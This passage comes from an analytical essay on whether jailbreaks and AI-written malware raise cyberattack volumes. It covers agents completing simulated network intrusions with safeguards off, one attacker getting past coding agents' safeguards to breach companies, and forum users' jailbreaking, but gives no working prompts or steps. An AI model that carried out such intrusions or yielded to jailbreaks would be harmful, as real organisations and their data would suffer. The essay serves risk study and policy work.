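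Novices who succeed this way may not have learned how to attack anything. Schachner and Wachter cite research in which people who used AI for an unfamiliar programming task learned less and weren't significantly faster. A person who depends on an agent can do little if the provider closes the account or the model starts refusing, so safeguards may matter more for novices as agents take over more of the work. Users of criminal forums still report needing skill, but the follow-up helps explain why Anthropic found only a weak link between banned users' skill and the rest of their risk scores.

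It is less clear whether a novice would need a jailbreak. RAND's summary of the follow-up mentions no refusals, although they had been common in the trial. Claude may have had little reason to refuse, because breaking into a practice system is a normal exercise for security students. If the agent would break into a real company's systems on equally simple instructions, a jailbreak would not make it more useful for these attacks. If it would refuse, a novice would need a jailbreak or another model, and could do less with the public version than RAND's follow-up suggests.

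### Practice targets and real victims

Both RAND studies used capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Every challenge has a solution, and nobody tries to stop the participant from reaching it. Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI agents may soon solve nearly all such challenges, and the challenges would then be useless for comparing models. They call for tests with active defenders and note that AI may be helping defenders too.

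How far an attacker gets can depend heavily on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which a human team from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, got into the networks of both organisations it tested. Staff at the water facility quickly isolated the intrusion and shut it down, but nobody at the government organisation acted on the security alerts. An AI agent that can solve practice challenges might do well against the government organisation and badly against the water facility.

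In July 2026 AISI noted that its simulated networks imposed no penalty on a model for setting off alerts. An agent could try one method after another until something worked, which might get it noticed within minutes on a well-monitored network. But many real victims' networks are more like the simulated ones than like well-monitored ones. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

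The challenges also tested attacks in general rather than malware writing. A model can probably write basic malware more easily than it can carry out these attacks, so the model's ability is unlikely to be the obstacle. Refusals might be a bigger obstacle, because a request for ransomware looks less like a student's exercise than a request for help with these challenges does. RAND's results are therefore better evidence about break-ins than about the AI-written malware in the original argument.

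Participants did not have to make money or avoid arrest either. A criminal who gets into a network still has to find something valuable, persuade the victim to pay and launder the proceeds. JadePuffer's operator had an agent that could destroy a company's records but apparently had no workable plan for selling them back. A novice might fail in the same way even with a much better agent.

Real attackers have some advantages over RAND's participants, though. They can spend weeks on an attack and, unlike someone working on a fixed challenge, can drop a difficult target and look for an easier one.

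At least one low-skilled attacker seems to have broken into real companies with coding agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 recovered agent sessions in which the attacker often gave only vague instructions and easily got past most of the agents' safeguards. The case shows that AI can make a novice more capable outside a laboratory, and that getting around safeguards can be part of it. A single case can't show how many novices fail, or whether this one would have found another way to attack.

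### What newer models can do

AISI's tests of models newer than those in RAND's follow-up suggest that agents now need even less help. The tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. In May, AISI reported that a later version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

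The two newest models had by then outperformed AISI's 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether progress had permanently accelerated. Its collection of shorter tasks had become too easy to measure these models well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. In December, Britain's NCSC called this result a significant step up.

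The models received only a goal. They formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both were slower than the attacks in RAND's follow-up, but the target was much harder, and most people could afford $168.

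Zero Energy answers the objection that agents can only follow routes left by a test's designers, but not the objection about defenders. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most real organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. AISI, like RAND in its follow-up, did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

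An ordinary customer also couldn't simply repeat the test, because AISI ran the models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps trying could still get an answer. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would produce at least one answer 83% of the time. But a 15-hour attack would require the model to keep cooperating while OpenAI monitored for misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

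Jailbreaks could therefore matter more than they did in 2025. A novice in RAND's trial who got past a chatbot's refusals would still have had to carry out the attack themselves. With a jailbreak that kept working on a model like Astra, a novice could get the model to do most of a skilled attacker's work as well as answer questions.

Open-weight models may offer much of the same help without a jailbreak. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, with Mythos, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. The two performed about equally well, though neither completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had published the model's weights in November, so users can remove its safeguards. A novice who can get Kimi running, or find someone to run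 it for them, no longer needs a jailbreak for attacks that require only the abilities of June's closed models.

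## Whether a shortage of malware limits the number of attacks

The fifth premise is that a lack of malicious code, or of the skill to write it, limits the number of attacks. If so, people who get hold of working malware should usually go on to use it. Police records from LockBit allow a rough test, because all of its affiliates had access to its ransomware. Britain's NCA announced in February 2024 that it had taken over the group's systems. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, gives figures for the 194 affiliates it had identified:

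| What the affiliates did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined LockBit | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| May have received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Up to 114 affiliates therefore paid thousands to join and never earned anything. They had ransomware, so something else stopped them from making money. Some may never have got into a suitable network, and 39 negotiated with victims but apparently received no payment. A few may have joined too late to finish an attack before the police intervened.

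The figures are better evidence of how much affiliates earned than of how many attacks they attempted. At least 119 affiliates attacked someone, and those attacks count towards attack volume whether or not the victims paid. LockBit's ready-made ransomware may well have made some of these attacks possible, but people who earn nothing from attacking have little reason to continue.

LockBit tried to rebuild after the police operation and kept attacking people, so it still had ransomware. But the number of active affiliates fell to 69, and its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%. Some affiliates probably moved to other brands, so total attacks may not have fallen as much.

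### What criminals say about AI on their forums

LockBit's affiliates were committed enough to pay a joining fee. Hughes and colleagues studied a wider and mostly less skilled group, the users of underground forums that anyone can join. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from plain-language instructions while giving the code little attention). The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

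Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because a single post containing a word such as "model" was enough to include the whole thread. The researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across topics that a statistical model had identified. A language model picked the other 2,603 as likely to concern AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of its picks were irrelevant, and relying on its picks alone would have made AI-assisted coding look much more common than it was. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

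The researchers found little sign that AI was turning novices into programmers. Users who could already code said that chatbots saved them time, mostly on ordinary software and often in their day jobs. One warned that people who didn't understand code would not know which part had broken or how to ask for a fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or to make a remote access trojan harder to detect. When one user showed off an AI-assisted attempt to get malware past antivirus software, another replied that security analysts would find such methods very easy to deal with.

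Most novices did not need new code, because forum members sold ready-made scripts and methods, and gave them away once they became less effective. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill matters only marginally to most cybercrime businesses and that coding did not limit their growth. Tedious work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into cash was a more common obstacle.

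Underground AI services attracted a lot of interest but few satisfied customers. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of AI crime and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed illegal subjects in very general terms. Others reported that the services could not produce usable code without a lot of expert help. The apparent developers of one much-publicised but short-lived service wrote that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions and that anyone could get equally good results with a known jailbreak. Discussion of these services declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

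They had some early success, but by the end of 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to jailbroken open models, which were slower and much less useful.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when people can get around them. A criminal business needs methods that last, and finding a new jailbreak every few days adds work and expense. They saw a similar effect in the sale of fake nude images, where customers paid about a dollar a picture for something that many of them presumably could not get a mainstream model to make. They suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work.

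This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding about code. If a shortage of malware does not limit the number of attacks, safeguards that make malware harder to write cannot be preventing many attacks. The safeguards probably matter more for fraud and harassment, where criminals want AI to produce large amounts of material.

Fraud is also where the researchers found AI in regular use. Forum members described using it to fill spam websites, run social media bots and talk to the victims of romance scams. They discussed these uses at length, so their silence about AI-written malware probably means that few of them were using it.

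### The forums in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the update. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful from it, and jailbreaks became more elaborate as AI companies blocked the simpler ones.

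Many users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they could not make money from it, so writing the program was not their only obstacle.

One weakness of the update, compared with the original study, is that a language model picked 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had found that such picks exaggerate how common AI-assisted coding is. But a separate count of product names also showed a rapid rise in mentions of Claude in early 2026, so the change was probably real. The update ends before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and attitudes may have changed again since.

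A larger problem is that open forums leave out invitation-only groups and people who talk only in private. Some conversations may have moved to Telegram or Discord, and anyone who has found a profitable use for AI has a good reason not to tell competitors. Hughes and colleagues reply that profitable methods usually end up for sale, so tools and guides should have appeared on the forums by now. That is a good answer for novices, who would be the main customers, but a weaker one for established gangs that build tools for their own use.

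### What happened when ransomware leaked

There is also evidence that free malware can bring in new attackers. Since September 2021, people have leaked the source code of several well-known ransomware families, along with builders, the programs that generate customised copies. According to Cisco Talos, the leaks let unsophisticated attackers make their own ransomware with little effort or knowledge, and the growing number of variants led to more frequent attacks. The security company SentinelLabs traced at least 10 imitators of the Babuk ransomware to a single leak in 2021 (The Record, *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*).

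The leaks are the closest thing to a real-world trial of free malware, and they suggest that supply mattered to some extent. But a new variant may not come from a new attacker, because an experienced affiliate might take leaked code, leave the operator and keep the whole ransom. Newcomers also tend to stay small. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, 21 new groups appeared in that quarter, but most listed fewer than ten victims.

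Even if Talos is right, the leaks make jailbreaks less important, because the Babuk leak made ransomware available for free more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

### How one bottleneck replaces another

Economic reasoning helps explain why people can have malware and still not attack more often. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, part of an early draft written with a panel of security experts, argues that automating part of an attack won't necessarily lead to many more successful attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000, and AI will make a large difference only if it affects that constraint.

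Some steps get harder the more often attackers repeat them, for example because easy targets run out. One of the panel's experts described how ransomware attacks jump when a cheap new exploit appears, then drop within a couple of weeks as attackers run out of vulnerable organisations. In forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, users describe the same problem in fraud. People who ran spam websites were earning less from each one, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to AI companions.

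Speeding up one step can also move the bottleneck to another. An attacker who steals twice as many passwords still needs somebody to log in, look around and decide what is worth taking. If that person is already busy, most of the extra passwords go unused.

More attacks also lead to better defence. An employee who reports a deceptive email may help an administrator block the rest of the campaign. If the damage becomes serious enough, software companies may put more effort into security and the police into arrests. Attackers who expect this sometimes hold back.

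Fear of retaliation may restrain some of them too. The institute gives the example of a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. The gang appears to have been LockBit, and the National Crime Agency found that the apology was largely for show. LockBit said it had blocked the affiliate, but the affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks and collected several ransoms. States may have better reasons for restraint, since a government that attacks another country's networks risks attacks on its own.

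Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* turns this reasoning into a test. A new AI ability will significantly increase the rate of attacks if:

- it helps with every step that limits the rate
- no important reaction, such as retaliation, is holding attacks down
- it does not help defenders to the same degree

Writing malware would pass the first part of this test only if nothing else were in short supply. For targeted phishing, the institute lists several bottlenecks, including finding targets, moving through a network and working out which data is valuable, but it does not list malware development as a separate step. However, the institute's judgements are forecasts, and the draft covers only phishing and attacks that flood websites with traffic, so the question remains open for ransomware.

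The test may also be too strict, because attackers are not all limited by the same thing. Free code could lead to an extra attack by someone like the owner of the hijacked televisions in Cisco Talos's study, even if most criminals are short of something other than code.

### Free malware in one ransomware operation

A successful ransomware operation needs more than malware. The Gentlemen, for example, appeared in mid-2025 and by early 2026 was the second most active ransomware group by number of published victims. It relies on affiliates, as LockBit did, and one administrator builds the ransomware and manages the payments.

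Part of the group's internal chats leaked in May 2026. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes nine people with different jobs. The administrator chose targets and assigned them to teams of two or three. One member looked for ways into networks, another specialised in stolen logins, and some got access from outside suppliers. Only the administrator seems to have been responsible for writing the ransomware.

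The group's administrator already uses AI to develop and maintain its ransomware, according to findings by the research group PRODAFT reported by Krebs on Security (2026), a news site that covers cybercrime. But the ransomware group grew largely by recruiting experienced affiliates, whom it offered 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 80%. If good ransomware were scarce, its supplier could demand a larger share. The terms suggest that people who know how to use ransomware are harder to find than the ransomware itself.

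The leaked files include one negotiation that began at $250,000 and ended with a payment of $190,000. Under the group's terms, the administrator would get $19,000 and the affiliates $171,000, which they often have to split among themselves. If the affiliates could get equally good ransomware for free, their income would rise by 11%. It would rise by 25% if the operator had been taking 20%, as LockBit did according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations*.

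The real saving would be smaller, because affiliates get more than ransomware in return for the commission. According to PRODAFT, the administrator of The Gentlemen also gives affiliates access to victims' networks. Affiliates owe the commission only if the victim pays, so it does not stop them from attempting an attack. An upfront fee like LockBit's is more of an obstacle, especially for a novice who is unsure of earning it back.

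To see what free malware would do to the number of attacks, consider an invented team of three affiliates:

| Step | Most victims the team can handle in a month | What free malware would change |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining ransomware | 100 | It would cost less, but the team already has enough |
| Getting into suitable networks | 12 | A little, since password stealers provide some access |
| Taking over the network and copying files | 4 | Very little, since this mostly takes skilled labour |
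| Negotiating and laundering the money | 8 | Nothing |

The team can complete only as many attacks as its slowest step allows:

attacks per month = smallest of 100, 12, 4 and 8 = 4

Free malware might raise the first number from 100 to 1,000, but the team would still complete four attacks a month.

AI-written malware would help the team more if security products had learned to recognise its existing ransomware. Suppose they block it on half of the networks, so that the team makes four attempts a month but succeeds only twice. A model that produced a new, undetected version could bring the number of successes back to four without increasing the number of attempts. Ransomware that gets past security products may therefore be scarce even when ransomware in general is plentiful.

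### Which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look for bottlenecks more systematically. They argue that the main danger is a sudden drop in the time, effort and knowledge needed for steps that used to be demanding. They chose a set of typical attacks based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat researchers. For each attack, they identify the stages that take people the most time, effort and knowledge, and those that are hardest to repeat against many targets. They then test whether a model can make those stages easier.

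For attacks that use malware, they list five bottlenecks:

- developing new malware
- avoiding detection
- getting the malware onto the target's systems
- keeping it there after a restart or a security scan
- communicating with it secretly

The first item seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found that coding was not the limiting step, because the two studies use different definitions. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as any stage where an attacker faces serious difficulty. Developing new malware is difficult, but that limits the number of attacks only if attackers need new malware. Most of the forum users in the Cambridge study were content with old scripts, whereas a spy agency trying to stay hidden for months would not be.

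The two studies agree more closely about what AI might change. Rodriguez and colleagues found that earlier tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected AI's potential to help attackers avoid detection and keep their access. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 12 of their 50 challenges. That score is far out of date, but attackers have since asked AI models for the kind of help with avoiding detection that concerned the researchers.

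Their method can also show why making malware easier to produce might save an attacker very little work. In a hypothetical attack that takes 100 hours, malware takes 5 hours, getting in takes 35, taking over the network takes 40, and collecting the money takes 20. An AI that did all the malware work would save 5 hours, while one that halved the work of taking over the network would save 20. If labour were the only limit on the number of attacks, the first AI would allow about 5% more attacks and the second 25% more.

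Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining the savings into an overall score for each model, possibly giving more weight to the most critical stages. The weights matter because a model that made already plentiful malware even cheaper could get a worrying score without leading to many more attacks.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI considers DeepMind's analysis far more detailed than its own and based on much better data. But it points out that DeepMind does not consider how defenders and attackers will respond to each other. DeepMind's stages also end when attackers have done what they wanted inside the victim's systems, so they leave out money laundering, which could be an important bottleneck for a ransomware gang.

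### Several bottlenecks at once

The sceptics' argument is strongest when the AI is a chatbot that only writes code. Agents can carry out more of an attack, and even the Golden Gate Institute expects a large effect once AI can help with all the steps that limit the rate of attacks. RAND's follow-up suggests that agents can already do much of the work of breaking into vulnerable systems. The administrator of The Gentlemen reportedly uses AI both to write ransomware and to help with work inside victims' networks.

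Suppose an agent could take over 40 networks a month for the invented team, instead of 4. The team would then complete 8 attacks, twice as many as before, because negotiating and laundering would become the slowest step. If AI also did most of that work, the team could complete 12, three times the original number, and access would become the limit. These would be serious increases, but far smaller than the tenfold improvement in the agent's own step.

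Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents running the business side of cybercrime before 2026. In the first half of 2026, they saw some forum users using agents for tedious administration and maintenance. They describe these uses as mundane, but they had earlier identified this sort of work as a barrier to growth. If agents do it well, that could matter more than a supply of new malware.

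Jailbreaks would cause only part of such an increase. A model is much more likely to refuse to take over a company's network than to refuse to maintain a server or answer customers' questions, which look innocent. In the example, a jailbreak might account for the rise from 4 attacks to 8, unless the team could do the same work with an uncensored model.

AI could also ease the shortage of skilled people without helping anyone write malware. Forum users increasingly complained in 2025 and 2026 that AI was taking away programming work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs may push experienced developers into crime, and that this could be AI's most important effect on crime. This is still speculation, but an unemployed programmer would help a criminal group more than a chatbot's code does.

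The argument about retaliation also applies less to some newcomers. One of the Golden Gate Institute's experts noted that many small countries cannot match today's criminal gangs, and AI could change that. Some of these governments might have less to lose than a major power. According to Krebs on Security, criminals who stay in Russia already have little to fear from foreign police, because the Russian government generally ignores them or makes use of them as long as they leave Russian victims alone.

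Better defence takes time, too. Companies have to test updates before installing them widely, because a faulty one can shut down their own systems, as happened in the July 2024 outages linked to the security company CrowdStrike. Attackers whose attempt fails can try again the next day. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* announces a 2026 report in which American experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. With enough investment, the advantage might later shift to defenders.

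That shift would not protect everyone equally. The Golden Gate Institute for AI points out that the fastest attackers can choose the slowest defenders. A large bank may respond to a new kind of attack within days, while a small company with no security staff may stay exposed for months. Easy targets could therefore remain long after the average organisation has adapted, especially if agents make it worthwhile to attack victims that were once too small to bother with.

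## What attack counts and forecasts show

If jailbreaks cause many additional attacks, the increase should eventually appear in crime and breach statistics. Reported cybercrime grew in 2025, but it was already growing quickly before chatbots, and none of the main counts separates attacks that AI made possible from those that would have happened anyway. Forecasters try to separate the two, but they have to guess how many people will attack and how often.

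### What the statistics count

A headline about "attacks" may refer to any of six quantities, and each can rise while the number of attackers stays the same:

| What people count | How it can rise without more attackers |
|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | Attackers automate their attempts, or a security company gains customers and so sees more of them |
| New malware samples | One program generates many slightly different copies, and analysts count each as new |
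| Victims named by ransomware groups | Groups exaggerate, or name more victims because fewer pay |
| Confirmed breaches | More organisations investigate and disclose, or researchers gain access to more cases |
| Complaints to police | More victims learn where to report |
| Money lost | Criminals choose richer victims, or one very large case raises the total |

The number of malware samples is an especially poor guide to the effect of AI. Attackers often use models to rewrite existing malware, which adds samples without necessarily adding attacks.

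Ransomware groups have a reason to exaggerate their number of victims, since a long list makes their threats more believable. *Episode 188* of the Center for Internet Security's podcast recommends "a healthy dose of distrust" towards attackers' claims.

Two carefully defined counts from the same data can give very different impressions. Verizon counts any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information as an incident, but counts it as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. Flooding a website with traffic is usually an incident but not a breach. In Verizon's 2026 data, financial firms had almost three times as many incidents as educational organisations (3,809 compared with 1,302) but nearly the same number of breaches (1,300 and 1,252).

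Neither definition covers an attempt that fails completely, so breach statistics can't measure attack volume. They would leave out most of a surge in attacks by incompetent newcomers.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official series for this question. IC3 is the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from the public and from businesses. The categories closest to malware and hacking changed as follows:

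| Complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 | +28% |
| Other malware | 659 | 441 | 893 | +36% |
| Data breaches | 3,727 | 3,204 | 3,963 | +6% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | −36% |

Ransomware complaints rose in both years. AI could have caused the rise by bringing in new attackers, but so could the better terms that ransomware operators now offer affiliates, or an increase in reporting by victims. The comparison starts in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't include earlier years against which to judge the rise.

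Phishing complaints fell by more than a third, although Britain's NCSC had expected AI to help novices most with deception. The fall doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because people may not notice a convincing message, or may report the fraud that follows instead of the message itself.

The other malware figures are too small and erratic to show a trend. Complaints fell by a third in 2024 and then doubled. Reported losses rose from $1.4 million to $19.4 million in one year, but a few expensive cases could account for most of the increase.

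The FBI's overall complaint totals go back much further. They rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 791,790 in 2020 and 1,008,597 in 2025, an increase of about 504,000 in the first five years and 217,000 in the next five. *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, places the sharpest rise during the COVID-19 pandemic.

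Losses also grew rapidly before chatbots:

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. In dollars, the average yearly increase was slightly larger in the later period, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion. Neither measure shows a clear break when chatbots arrived.

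These totals also mostly measure fraud rather than malware. Fraud made up 85% of reported losses in 2025, and investment scams alone cost victims $8.6 billion. Reported ransomware losses were $32 million, about 0.15% of the total, so they could double without visibly changing it.

The FBI warns that its ransomware figure is artificially low. The figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and it excludes cases that victims report directly to FBI field offices. Some victims also report no loss. For comparison, Murray and colleagues cite an estimate by the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024.

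The FBI labelled 22,364 of the 2025 complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). This label is more likely to cover faked voices or videos than programs that a model helped to write, because a victim may recognise a fake.

### Verizon's breach counts

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The previous edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International. The breach count therefore rose by about 80%, though the number of organisations that criminals broke into may not have risen by the same proportion.

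Verizon compiles its data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate attacks. It says the latest total is the most breaches it has ever examined and that the number of cases it examines keeps growing each year. A new contributor with thousands of cases would raise the total even if attacks had fallen.

The data are also old by AI standards. They run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), although Verizon's summary puts the end in November. Verizon acknowledges in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that they predate the latest AI models. They end almost a year before the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September 2026.

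Verizon's percentages are more useful than its totals, because they depend less on how many cases it received. These were the main ways into victims' systems:

| Way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Abusing stolen or weak credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story) | 6% |

Exploiting vulnerabilities topped the list for the first time in the report's 19 editions. AI is good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but Verizon's researchers think slow patching contributed more to the change, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. They expect newer AI models to make the problem worse.

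Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had 50% more to fix. Existing attackers could therefore have broken into more organisations just because more were exposed for longer.

Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches, up from 44%. Applied to Verizon's totals, those shares imply that ransomware cases roughly doubled, from about 5,400 to 10,600. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by only 14% between 2024 and 2025. Murray and colleagues also cite a Check Point report that ransomware attacks rose 126% in the first quarter of 2025. The three figures cover different places and periods, so they could all be correct, but someone looking for evidence of an AI-driven surge could cite only the figure that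 best supported it.

Attackers may also be making up for lower ransom income by attacking more victims, which would raise the count without any new attackers or help from AI. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

### AI-enabled attacks and additional attacks

CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled adversary activity, and IBM found that attackers had used AI in one in four breaches. Both figures measure how much attackers use AI, though people often quote them as evidence that AI is causing more attacks.

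CrowdStrike's figure covers activity by attackers it links to AI. The recorded activity can rise because an established group starts using a chatbot, or because analysts discover that the group has been using one all along. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and analysts link 100 of them to AI in the first year and 189 in the second. Recorded AI-enabled activity would rise by 89% even though the total number of attacks stayed the same.

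IBM's figure is a share of breaches, so it leaves out failed attacks and doesn't measure what the attackers would have done without AI. It does allow a rough upper limit on how much AI raised the number of breaches. At IBM's rate, attackers used AI in 250 of every 1,000 breaches. If none of those 250 would have happened without AI, there would have been 750 breaches, and AI raised the number by a third. The true increase could be anywhere from zero, if all 250 would have happened anyway, to a third, provided that AI did not also displace other attacks and that investigators noticed every use of it.

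Jailbreaks must account for an even smaller part, because an attack in which a model only translated an email would count as "AI-enabled" without involving malware, a refusal or a jailbreak.

### Why AI's share of losses is hard to detect

A better estimate of the damage from cybercrime would help only a little. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviews 27 estimates that range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. It notes that security companies have a commercial incentive to publish high numbers.

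The researchers built their own estimate from three sources: a British government survey of businesses, an American academic survey of individuals, and figures for worldwide spending on security. They scaled both surveys up to the whole world:

| Cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and the cost of responding | $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | $100 billion |
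| Total | $500 billion |

Their 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the damage by 20%, from $500 billion to $600 billion a year, the extra $100 billion would be enough to reach the danger thresholds that some AI companies have set. But the new total would still be well inside the interval, and the researchers conclude that nobody could detect the increase directly.

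Researchers can sometimes measure a change in damage even when they are uncertain about its level. A survey that always misses half of all losses could still show that they had risen by 20%. A bigger problem is that the errors also change, as victims become more or less willing to report and officials redefine crimes. Even a reliable 20% rise would have several possible causes.

The total also includes spending on defence. If companies responded to news about AI by spending another $50 billion on security, the measured cost of cybercrime would rise by 10%, even if attacks fell as a result.

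Estimates of simpler quantities also conflict. Murray and colleagues found figures for the average ransom payment ranging from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, though not all for the same year. Two sources estimated that around 30% of victims pay, while a Sophos survey implied more than 56%, possibly because Sophos asked companies about their worst attack.

### SaferAI's forecasts

Since past data cannot isolate the effect of AI, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere tried to model it. In their December 2025 report, Murray and colleagues described nine kinds of attack and estimated the yearly damage from each, first without useful AI and then with the best models of the time:

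| Scenario | Attackers | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Amateurs | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding websites with traffic | Professional criminals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small businesses | A gang of about ten | Higher |
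| Ransomware against large companies | A gang of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Leading state hackers | Higher |
| Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Leading state hackers | Higher |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | The most capable state units | Lower |

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate how AI changes these factors, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked how likely an attacker would be to get through a given stage of the attack with access to an AI model that can solve a given test.

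Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. They then discussed their differences and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The two falls in risk may not be real. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow or mislead very skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages even where they predicted little change.

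#### How many more attacks

Murray and colleagues also compared attack volume with and without AI. It was generally higher with AI, and the increase was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. In the espionage scenario, it was lower with the AI of the time. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk, partly because the simulated experts thought that attacking more often would attract police attention and require more equipment.

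The ransomware scenario shows how the calculation works. Without AI, the researchers assumed that 10 gangs each attack 200 small businesses a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this against what criminals might earn. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible.

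The simulated experts also estimated how AI would change the first two numbers. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
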